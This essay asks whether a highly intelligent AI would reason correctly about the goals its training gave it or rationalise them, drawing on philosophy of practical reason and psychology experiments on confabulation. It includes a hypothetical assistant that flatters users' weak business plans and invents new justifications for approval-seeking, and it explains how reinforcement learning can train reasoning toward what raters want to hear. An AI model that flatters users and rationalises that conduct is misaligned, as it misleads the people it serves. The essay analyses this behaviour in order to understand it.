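# Would a highly intelligent AI reason correctly about its goals, or rationalise the ones it inherited?

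## What is the difference between reasoning about a goal and rationalising it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system gets its goals, or whatever functions as its goals, from training. Developers train today's assistants on a vast amount of human writing and then on judgements of their answers, and no engineer specifies line by line what the finished system will favour or avoid. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what a highly intelligent system trained this way would do if it examined its own goals. It might find the goals that rest on mistakes and drop them, or it might produce good-sounding reasons for keeping the goals it already had, as people often do with the values they were raised with. These outcomes could look much the same from outside, because the system would offer fluent arguments for its goals either way.

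### Goals and reasons

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If a woman saves money for a house so that she can live near her grandchildren, saving the money and owning the house are instrumental goals, and living near her grandchildren is a final goal if she wants it for its own sake. Instrumental rationality is choosing means well suited to one's goals, whatever those goals are, so a careful poisoner is highly rational in this sense. Behaviour alone often doesn't show which kind of goal an agent has. A miser and a prudent saver both put money away every month, and the difference shows only when money stops being useful to them, because the saver then stops saving.

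Rationalising is constructing reasons for a conclusion, choice or goal already settled on other grounds. The closely related term motivated reasoning means weighing evidence and arguments so that they favour a conclusion the reasoner already finds attractive. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) link the two in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. On their definition, a person rationalises when something with little bearing on whether a conclusion is justified, such as self-interest, makes her favour that conclusion and then biases how she searches for justifications and assesses the ones she finds.

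They later gave an example in a commentary on the psychologist Fiery Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020). A cashier at a newsstand hands Dana $20 in change instead of $1. Dana notices, but tells herself that a man who can't count out change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so this makes them even. She keeps the money. If she had watched a stranger do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

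### A test for rationalising

It is hard to fault any one of Dana's sentences, since the cashier was careless and the newspaper was damp. The problem is how Dana arrived at them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on human rationality and the risks of AI, made this point with a parable in *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one holds a diamond. The boxes carry signs, none wholly reliable. For example, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds, and a shiny surface may count against a box. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more, and box B's owner wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the lines above with every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A. A curious inquirer lists all the signs on both boxes on another sheet, and only then calculates the bottom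 line, an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B. A reader might find the two sheets equally persuasive, but different signs would have changed the inquirer's conclusion, while the arguer's would have changed only if box A's owner had paid more.

Suppose there are 100 such auctions, the diamond is in box B in 50 of them, and the owners' bids have nothing to do with where it is. If B's owner bids higher 60 times, the arguer declares for B 60 times, and the diamond is there in about 30 of those. A listener who hears the arguer declare for B should therefore still put the probability at 50%, as before. Now suppose the inquirer reads the signs well enough to name the right box four times in five. The inquirer names B in 40 of the 50 auctions where B holds the diamond and in 10 of the 50 where it doesn't, so 40 of those 50 declarations, or 80%, are right. A declaration D supports a claim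 C to the degree that P(D | C), the probability of hearing D if C is true, exceeds P(D | not C), the probability of hearing it if C is false. For the arguer the two are equal, however eloquent the arguments written above the conclusion.

In a sequel, *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that reasoning moves forward from evidence to a conclusion the reasoner does not yet know, while rationalising starts with a known conclusion and works backward to find arguments for it. In the first essay's example, a driver hears the brakes squeal, dreads the bill, and looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing. The driver is actually following a rule never to repair anything expensive, and the driver's safety depends on whether that rule is good, not on the reasons found afterwards. On this view, an argument is only as reliable as the process that determined its conclusion.

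One test of whether someone is reasoning, about goals or anything else, is whether her conclusion would have changed if the reasons had pointed the other way. Dana almost certainly fails this test. If the newspaper had been dry and the cashier competent, she would have found another justification, and when the money goes to a stranger she reaches the opposite verdict. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a symptom of rationalisation in conversation. If someone believes A because of B, a critic can change her mind by refuting A, refuting B, or showing that B does not support A. A rationaliser who loses B offers a new reason, C, and the real basis of her belief never comes up for discussion.

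The test does not settle whether a conclusion is true. The clever arguer's box may well hold the diamond. Yudkowsky warned against using the idea on one's opponents, since "you are only arguing cleverly" is itself a clever thing to say, and even a hired arguer who says the sun is shining is probably right. Someone can also fail the test partially. A reader commenting on *The Bottom Line* imagined a person who starts with an answer of 65 where an unbiased analysis would give 45, and whom the evidence then moves as far as 55. The commenter thought such a bias may wear away over many rounds, as it often does in science.

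A conclusion can survive the loss of an argument without being a rationalisation. A mathematician who has proved a theorem in three ways is not rationalising if she still believes it after a student finds a hole in a fourth proof. The test is whether the whole history of the belief, including what happened before the present argument, is sensitive to reasons. This test is fairly easy to apply to instrumental goals, because whether a means serves its end is a matter of fact. But people disagree about what could count as a reason against a final goal, and about whether final goals can be correct at all. Even so, one can check whether the considerations an agent cites for a final goal have anything to do with why it has that goal.

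### An assistant considers approval

Suppose an assistant seeks approval because it was trained on people's ratings of its answers. Asked whether approval is worth pursuing, it might say yes because people mostly approve of answers that solve their problem, ratings are quick and cheap to collect, and without them it would lose touch with what its users need. Or it might reach the same conclusion by arguing that people are the best judges of their own interests, their approval expresses that judgement, and an assistant that put its own opinion above theirs would be high-handed. Both arguments are respectable, and a reader might judge them equally good.

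Suppose instead that the records show users giving their highest ratings to answers that praise weak business plans, and that a year later many of these users have lost their savings. The first assistant concludes that approval is a poor guide wherever people would rather hear good news, and stops relying on it there. The second says that encouragement is valuable in itself. When it learns that the users themselves now wish they had heard the truth, it says that hindsight has distorted their judgement, although its whole case had rested on their judgement. Had the records shown the flattered users prospering, it would have cited them as evidence, so it reaches the same conclusion whatever the facts are and changes only its reasons.

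The first assistant treats approval as an instrumental goal, a sign of something else it cares about, and stops pursuing it when the sign is misleading. The second assistant has approval as a final goal but defends it as if it were instrumental. If it had instead reported that it sought approval for its own sake, its goal might still be bad, but it would not be rationalising.

An assistant that rejected approval-seeking could have the same fault. If the raters had liked a show of independence, training might have produced an assistant that denounced approval-seeking whatever the records showed. Approval is therefore an awkward subject for such a system to reason about aloud, because anything it says on the question could also win or lose approval. The pressure that created the goal may also have shaped the argument about it.

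### Why people rationalise

The obvious way to apply the test is to ask the reasoner. Experiments on people suggest that the reply is often worth little. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed the evidence on how well people report the causes of their own judgements and added a series of small studies. In two of these, interviewers in shops, posing as consumer researchers, asked passers-by which of four articles of clothing was the best quality. 378 people judged four different nightgowns and 52 judged four pairs of nylon stockings. The stockings were identical. People nonetheless preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.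 (The researchers had stumbled on the effect while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.)

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and were later asked to name a detergent. One of the pairs, "ocean-moon", was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

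Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this position infer the cause of their judgement from a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than observing the cause directly. The best support comes from a study in which 152 students read a harrowing episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them with one or two descriptive passages cut. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that the students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read a passage about the messiness of a baby's crib said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passages wrongly predicted nearly the same pattern of effects, so the readers' accounts of their own reactions were no more accurate than outsiders' guesses.

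This makes the counterfactual test hard to apply to oneself. "Would I have concluded differently if the facts had been different?" is a question about causes, and people seem to answer it from the same stock of plausible theories. Nisbett and Wilson cite Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress the more bystanders there are. Latané and Darley asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and the subjects persistently denied it. Other people, who only heard the experiments described, predicted that bystanders would make no difference to their own behaviour.

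An experiment by Bem and McConnell, also in Nisbett and Wilson's review, comes closer to the case of goals. Students wrote essays against their own opinion. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write shifted towards the opinion they had defended, a standard result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students reported their new opinion as the old one, whereas a control group remembered accurately. A person whose evaluations have changed in this way cannot examine the change, because she is not aware of it.

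These results have limitations. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only part of the cause, so the reasons people gave could have been partly correct. And the theory allows for accurate reports when the real cause is conspicuous and is the kind of thing people expect to be a cause. People should therefore be wrong mostly about influences they would not think of or would find silly. Dispositions left over from upbringing, or from an AI's training, could easily be such influences.

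The stockings study is also limited because it exposes the error only across a group, so no single shopper's explanation can be proved false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that although Nisbett and Wilson's paper became one of the most cited in its field, no research programme had carried the work on. Their own method can reveal the error in individuals. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Some people had two seconds to decide, some five, and some as long as they liked. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuror's trick with a hidden card to hand over the face the person had just rejected, then asked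 them to explain their choice.

Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of the 354 switched trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. The detection rate was no higher when the two faces looked very different. Three raters scored all the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence without knowing which were for switched faces. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the participant had never made. Some participants explained a switched choice by naming features that only the wrong face had, as if a man who had chosen a blonde woman said he picked her for her dark hair. Johansson and Hall call the effect choice blindness.

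They also raised the more radical possibility that invented reasons are the norm, and that truthful ones are the exception and need proof. Their data do not establish this. Choosing between two strangers' faces has no real consequences, and most people never have the results of their decisions secretly swapped. In some switched trials, participants also still gave their original reason. One, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled. But the experiment does establish that a sincere, detailed and confident explanation can have no connection with the choice it explains.

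Nobody in these studies had much to gain from the answers they gave, and Nisbett and Wilson had avoided situations that touched people's pride. So people invent reasons even without a motive to deceive themselves, and having a motive makes them more likely to do so. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Both affect reasoning through the strategies people use to recall, construct and evaluate beliefs. Someone who wants accuracy relies on the strategies that seem most appropriate to the question, while someone who wants a certain answer relies on those most likely to produce it. But Kunda stressed that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a seemingly reasonable justification for it, so Dana might have handed back the $20 if no excuse had come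 to mind.

Kunda was writing about human beings, but if the need for plausible justifications is what limits motivated reasoning, that limit would be weaker for a highly intelligent reasoner. Being better at building arguments, it could justify more of the conclusions it wanted to reach, though greater intelligence might also bring other safeguards.

### When inventing reasons is useful

In a comment on Yudkowsky's second essay, a reader called Adirian objected that working backward isn't always bad. People often don't know how they reached a conclusion, and looking for reasons afterward can recover what went into it so that they can inspect it. Cushman developed a version of this idea into a full theory. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the best-known account of rationalising, people find it unpleasant when their actions clash with their beliefs or desires, and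 since they can't undo the action, they adjust the beliefs or desires instead. Cushman compares this to explaining eating by hunger, because it identifies the motive but doesn't explain why natural selection would have produced it, when changing one's beliefs to fit one's mistakes should make those beliefs worse.

Cushman answers that much of our behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, rather than from reasoning or error. These push people to act without consulting their beliefs and desires, but they tend to be useful because natural selection shaped our instincts, learning from reward shaped our habits, and cultural evolution shaped our norms. They therefore contain information that the reasoning part of the mind may lack. A person can extract it by working out which beliefs and desires would have made her action rational, and then adopting them. Cushman calls the result a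 useful fiction. For example, a taboo in Fiji leads pregnant women to avoid certain seafoods, most of which are toxic. A woman who explains her avoidance by supposing that these foods are dangerous is wrong about her motive, since she was only following the custom, but her belief about the food is right, and she can use it to work out that she shouldn't feed them to the sick.

What keeps such inventions from running wild is that they resemble a sound form of inference. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a belief given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the belief, multiplied by how probable the belief was beforehand:

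P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

Someone might recoil from a snake without knowing why. The belief that snakes bite would make recoiling sensible, but so would the belief that they shoot crossbows. She can separate the two by checking them against everything else she knows about animals, which counts against crossbows.

The same procedure can create goals. A tennis player falls into the habit of rushing to the net after serving because it has tended to win her points. When asked why, she explains that she was trying to press her advantage while her opponent was off balance, and from then on she has a new subgoal that she can use in planning. An assistant with a habit of pleasing people might likewise notice the habit, infer that it must want approval, and begin to pursue approval deliberately.

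It is less certain than textbooks suggest whether people's desires shift like this, and by how much. Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked participants into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. The participants then came to like the supposed choice more, by 0.06 of a point on a six-point scale. Several commentators on Cushman's article emphasised how small such effects are, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. Cushman replied that laboratory tricks are a poor test because the experimenters assign the "choice" at random, so it contains no information and a sensible person would learn very little from it. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that the standard experiments cannot confirm the theory.

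The main objection came from Ellis and Schwitzgebel, who used Dana as their example. Cushman had described people who act first and explain later, but Dana argues herself into a judgement before she acts, and perhaps could not have acted without it. She doesn't draw on inherited wisdom to reach that judgement. Her wish to keep $19 distorts her thinking, and because she never mentions it, no one can argue with her about it. Ellis and Schwitzgebel doubted that a theory about passing useful information from one part of the mind to another could cover such cases, which they thought were the typical ones.

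Cushman conceded most of this. He accepted that there are at least two kinds of rationalising and adopted the names that another commentator, Tomer Ullman, had given them. Self-serving rationalising generally makes reasoning worse, while self-benefitting rationalising generally improves it. Cushman allowed that one mechanism may produce both. When the psychologist Jesse Graham pointed out that whole nations have rationalised atrocities, Cushman conceded that "what is fit for nature may be unfit for ethics". His theory was about what helps organisms survive and reproduce.

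The concession brings Cushman closer to Yudkowsky than his title suggests. If one mechanism produces both kinds of rationalising, a person with a fluent reason for an old habit cannot tell from the reason which kind it is. That depends on what formed the habit. The Fijian taboo grew out of generations of experience with poisonous fish, whereas Dana's excuses came from a twenty-dollar note. Inferring a goal from an inherited disposition is only as reliable as the process that produced the disposition, which for an AI is training.

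### How a language model acquires its dispositions

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then usually trained further to act as an assistant. It starts as a vast network of adjustable numbers that encodes no knowledge. Developers feed it passages of text, have it assign a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the one that came next becomes more probable. They do this over trillions of words from books, websites, computer code and conversations. To predict human writing well, the network has to learn the patterns in how people argue, which include excuses and special pleading as well as proofs.

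Next the developers train the model on sample answers of the kind they want, and then apply reinforcement learning, which is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that imitates such people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree. Recent models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before its answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning tends to precede high-scoring answers. In arithmetic, where a checker has the correct result, this favours reasoning that finds it, but when the score reflects what a rater hoped to hear, the model learns to reason towards that conclusion. The text it was first trained on already contains many examples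 of people defending what they had decided beforehand.

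## Can reason judge final goals, or only the means to them?

To correct a goal that its training instilled, an AI would need some standard that the goal could fail to meet. Philosophers have proposed several, and some ask much more of an agent than others. In rough order of strength, an agent might count as reasoning correctly about its goals if it meets one or more of these:

1. It takes effective means to its ends.
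2. It has consistent preferences.
3. It wants what it would want if it knew the relevant facts and thought clearly.
4. It works out what its vague goals amount to.
5. It responds to reasons that hold whatever it happens to want.

Suppose a charity puts an AI system in charge of its projects and a $10,000 reserve, and training has given the system one final goal, to help people. The goal doesn't specify whom to help, or whether helping people means giving them what they ask for. What counts as a mistake about such a goal depends on which standard one accepts.

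### Taking the means to one's ends

The classic argument that reason judges only means comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Reason, he held, either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and neither activity alone moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. If he cared about neither, the total would not move him to do anything. Hume inferred that reason cannot resist an impulse either, because only a contrary impulse can do that, and reason cannot produce one. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

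Hume's second argument was that a passion, which for him includes any desire, cannot contradict the truth because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent how things are. A man's anger doesn't represent anything, any more than his thirst or his being over five foot tall does. Hume allowed that a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought the fault lies in the judgement and not in the passion. On this view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched has made no error of reasoning.

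By this standard, the charity's system makes a mistake if it buys mosquito nets for a district without mosquitoes, or spends $4,000 on leaflets when a few phone calls would have reached the same people. Its goal would not count as a mistake even if it were to hurt people instead of helping them.

Hume also explained why this seems so implausible. He argued that some desires, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for conclusions of reason. If he was right, an agent is most likely to misdescribe its dispositions when they are calm and steady.

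The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), replied on behalf of Immanuel Kant that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends. Suppose the charity's system knows it could vaccinate 500 children for $1,000 but leaves the money in the bank. If its ends are whatever it is most strongly disposed to pursue, its inaction shows that it wanted to keep the money more than it wanted to help, and it has made no mistake. Its inaction can be a mistake only if it has some reason to pursue the goal of helping even when it is more inclined to do something else.

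A Humean can answer that the rule requires only that the system's ends and means fit together. The system should either take the means or give up the end, and it is inconsistent if it goes on planning to help while refusing the obvious way to do so. This seems to me enough to save the rule, but the requirement of fit is itself a norm that binds the system whether or not it wants to comply. Korsgaard's argument therefore makes it harder to accept means-end reasoning while dismissing every other demand of reason as mysterious, though it does not by itself show which ends an agent should adopt.

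### Consistent preferences and the money pump

Consistency is a slightly stronger demand. Suppose the charity can run only one project at a time, and the system prefers tutoring to a food bank, the food bank to legal advice, and legal advice to tutoring. A contractor charges $100 for each change of project, and each preference is strong enough that the system will pay this. Starting with tutoring and $10,000, it pays to switch to legal advice, then to the food bank, then back to tutoring. It is now running the project it started with and has $9,700. After 33 such rounds it would have $100 left, and the fees would have helped only the contractor.

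Philosophers call this a money pump. Each of the three preferences may be reasonable on its own. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) used the same kind of circle to illustrate how a set of desires can be irrational even if no single desire in it is.

The simple money pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the system knows that it will get at most three offers and that refusing one ends the series. Working backwards, it sees that it would accept the last offer and finish with tutoring and $9,700. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between that outcome and keeping legal advice with $9,900. It prefers legal advice to tutoring, so it refuses. It has paid $100 once for a project it prefers to the original one, so by its own preferences it is no worse off. Defenders of money pumps need cleverer sequences that work even on agents that know every offer in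 advance.

Even after a successful money pump, the system can repair its preferences by reversing any one of the three, and consistency doesn't favour one reversal over another. A system that always ranked projects by how much harm they did would also be consistent.

### Must a rational agent maximise something?

Many writers on AI risk have drawn a much larger conclusion from arguments of this type, that a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, one gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies the number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising this quantity if and only if its preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. Writing X ≽ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y" and X ≻ Y for "the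 agent strictly prefers X to Y", these are:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

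The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), pointed out that this theorem does not mention exploitation. Writers had cited it, along with several others, as proof that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems states this. The Dutch book results, for instance, concern degrees of belief and put no constraint on preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps do connect preferences with losses, but they are arguments rather than theorems, and they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

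His main target was completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

There is a money pump for people like her. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar taken away A−. First she can either keep A or move on to a choice between B and A−. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she might move on. She doesn't prefer B to A− either, so she might then pick A−, and she ends up a dollar worse off than if she had stayed put. But at neither step did her preferences force her to choose as she did. Thornley proposed a policy that keeps her safe, which is never to choose an option she likes strictly less than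 one she has already turned down. Having given up A, she takes the album. He showed that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. So an agent can be immune to these pumps without being an expected-utility maximiser. (The policy is no rescue for the charity's circular system, whose strict preferences are not transitive.)

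A defender of the larger conclusion can reply that an agent that only avoids losses may still miss gains. Suppose the charity's system cares about tutoring and housing, and prefers one outcome to another only if it is better on one count and no worse on the other. A coin toss will decide which of two offers it gets. Heads would let it tutor five more children but house one family fewer, and tails would let it house five more families but tutor one child fewer. Each offer alone falls in a gap in the system's preferences, so it might turn down whichever one arrives. But a plan, made before the toss, to accept either offer would yield on average two more children tutored and two more families housed, since (5 − 1)/2 = 2. By its own standard, the system should commit to that plan. The more choices it plans for together, the more it will act as though it had a fixed rate of exchange between tutoring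 and housing, and so a complete ranking.

Thornley could accept the plan and deny that it closes the gap, because a gap permits the system to accept either offer. The disagreement would then be about whether good planning makes an agent act like a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than that reason requires it to be one. I think the reply is somewhat persuasive as a prediction about capable systems, but it does very little to constrain their goals. Any rate between five children per family and five families per child would lead the system to accept both offers, and an AI could make perfectly coherent choices while pursuing almost anything.

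### What one would want if fully informed

In *Internal and external reasons*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, we can explain what he did, and he acted rationally relative to his false belief. But it would be very odd to say that he had a reason to drink it. Williams concluded that a person's reasons depend on their "subjective motivational set", corrected for false beliefs. The set contains desires, but also loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and dispositions to value things, and none of these need be selfish.

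Deliberation can change a person's set of motivations. Someone may want an outcome because he hasn't imagined living with it, and stop wanting it once he does. Reason can therefore do more than the slogan that it is the "slave of the passions" suggests. If the charity's system had come to value keeping families in their present homes as an end in itself, it might stop valuing that after learning in detail how the damp was harming the children.

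Parfit called the general form of this standard the Deliberative Theory. On this theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve what he would want at the time of acting if he knew all the relevant facts, thought clearly and had nothing distorting his judgement. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith refined it by asking what a person's fully rational self would want his actual self to do, as an adviser would, rather than what the rational self would do in his place. A squash player who has lost and is furious enough to hit his opponent should not cross the court to shake hands, although a calmer version of him would. Similarly, a fully informed version of the charity's system might answer a patient's question about drug doses directly, but it would want the actual system, which makes mistakes about doses, to send the patient to a pharmacist.

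Parfit objected that someone might deliberate ideally and still prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger. A defender of the theory could say that nobody who wanted this would be thinking clearly. If he means this as a definition, he has already decided which desires are irrational, and deliberation plays no part in identifying them. If he means it as a prediction, it may be false, and Parfit thought it hard to know. Smith hoped that fully rational advisers would all converge on the same basic desires. Williams's account does not guarantee this, since everyone deliberates from the motivations he already has. The prediction seems even less certain for an AI, whose starting motivations need not resemble any human's.

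### Working out a vague goal

So far, the goal of helping people has stayed the same while the system learned about the world. But much of people's thinking about their goals is about what would count as achieving them. Williams gave the example of someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would make one. Going to the theatre would itself be the entertaining evening, whereas taking a taxi there might only help to bring it about.

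The American philosopher Henry Richardson calls this kind of step specification. The agent replaces a vague end with a more definite one, for example by adding who is to benefit and in what circumstances, so that achieving the definite end also achieves the original. The charity's system might take helping people to mean giving them what they ask for, improving their health, or enabling them to get what they would choose if they understood their options. If a man asks for money to gamble with, what the system should do depends on which version it has adopted. Richardson thinks the agent should choose the version that fits best with its other ends and judgements. This is a use of reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements until they agree.

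By this standard, the system is mistaken about its goal, and not just about the means, if it counts people as helped whenever they press a button marked "satisfied", because pressing the button is only a sign of help. A Humean can accept this, since the mistake is judged against the original end. For the same reason, the method can't correct an end that is bad to begin with. Someone who wants to hurt people can specify that end just as carefully.

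Specification also leaves plenty of room for rationalising. The approval-seeking assistant that praised weak business plans could decide that helping people means giving them answers they rate highly, and present this as a discovery about what help is. To tell whether it was rationalising, we would need to know whether it would have reached the same definition if its training had rewarded something else.

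### Reasons that hold whatever one wants

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he must join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams supposed that the family would still insist even if they knew that no deliberation could lead Owen from his existing motives to enlisting. They would then be claiming that he has an external reason, one that holds whatever his motives are.

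Williams doubted that any such claim is true. If something is a reason for acting, someone must be able to act on it, and it must then help to explain what he does. But the mere truth that Owen has a reason to enlist can't explain his enlisting, since it was supposed to be true even while he was unmoved. He would have to come to believe it through correct deliberation, and acquire a new motive by doing so. Williams asked what Owen could be deliberating from. If he could reason his way from his present motives to the new one, he had an internal reason all along. Otherwise, it is unclear why the change counts as correct deliberation rather than conversion.

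Parfit denied that reasons have to start from motives. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), he described a reason as a fact that counts in favour of something, and held that facts can count in favour of wanting as well as of doing. If a stranger is in pain, that fact is a reason both to help her and to want to help her. Desire-based theories start from what a person already wants, and on these theories nobody can have a reason to want something for its own sake. On Parfit's value-based theory, the reason comes from the features of the thing wanted, not from the desire. In *Reasons and Persons*, he agreed with Hume that a desire cannot be false, but replied that reasoning is not concerned only with truth and falsity. He argued that a desire can still be criticised because it gives its owner no good reason to act.

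This doesn't refute Williams, who could ask how Parfit's facts can be reasons for someone who is unmoved by them. Parfit would say that whether a fact counts in favour of an action is a separate question from whether it moves anyone. Neither can establish his view from premises the other accepts, so much of the debate depends on examples.

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit held that the man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains, and its falling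 on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

Parfit objected to patterns of concern that draw an arbitrary line, not to odd desires in general. He saw no fault in loving cold showers or wanting there to be parsley on the moon. In another of his cases, a man gives generously to victims of fire and flood who live less than a mile from his home, and nothing to those who live a mile and a quarter away, though he has no policy of limiting his giving. Parfit thought this irrational. He did not think it irrational to care more about one's own community, and he thought caring about nobody was deplorable but perhaps not irrational. If training had given the charity's system the same one-mile boundary, the system could be efficient, consistent and fully informed, and would clearly fail only the last of the five standards.

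Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that all reasons depend on what agents value, defended the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Richard Chappell (2009) set out her argument and replied to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Street first considered a man whose attitude changes at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets what he arranged on Monday. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a new agent took over his body each week. So she imagined another man, Indy, who stays indifferent through Tuesday itself. In her detailed description, Indy resembles a Buddhist monk who keeps his distance from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, and his preferences no longer look mad.

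Chappell replied that Indy's Tuesdays are then different from his other days, so he may just prefer the pain that makes him suffer less. To isolate indifference to Tuesdays as such, Chappell had Indy choose between two kinds of suffering produced by a machine. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday while believing it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the suffering, or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

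I think Chappell is right that Indy differs from Parfit's man, who cares about his pain while he is having it. But Chappell's last step relies on the intuition that choosing Tuesday is irrational, and a determined Humean denies that. The Humean can call Parfit's man unfortunate, or impossible to live with, and still find no mistake in his reasoning.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, discusses a later argument of Parfit's that raises the same problem for desire-based theories without relying on days of the week. Parfit argued that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and that desire-based theories are false because they cannot account for this reason. Sobel accepts that everyone has this reason. A desire-based theorist might try to account for it by counting the sufferer's future desire for relief, but then a person's reasons would no longer depend only on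 what he wants now.

Rejecting preferences as arbitrary can also rule out ones that seem reasonable. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit imagined a critic of the common habit of caring more about the near future. The critic says that evolution gives all animals this bias, but that rational beings can review what they inherit and see that timing alone gives no reason to care less about a pain. Parfit then described a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. That preference also depends only on timing, so the critic must call it irrational too, and hardly anyone can believe that. Parfit suggested that we would be happier without it, but he also insisted that an attitude can be bad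 for us without being irrational. A reasoner who tried to remove every arbitrary-looking preference it inherited might therefore remove some worth keeping.

### What these views imply for an AI

If Parfit is right, an AI could be well informed and perfectly consistent and still be wrong about its final goals. It could correct them by examining what it is pursuing, for example by asking what difference the second mile makes to a flood victim. His view does not imply that a highly intelligent system would do this, and it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

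If Williams is right, what an AI has reason to pursue depends on the motivations its training gave it. Two systems with different motivations could reason without error and reach opposed goals, and neither would be mistaken. Each could still be wrong about its own reasons, since Williams allowed that an agent can believe it has a reason it lacks or overlook one it has. Smith's version allows for more criticism, but only if fully rational advisers would agree.

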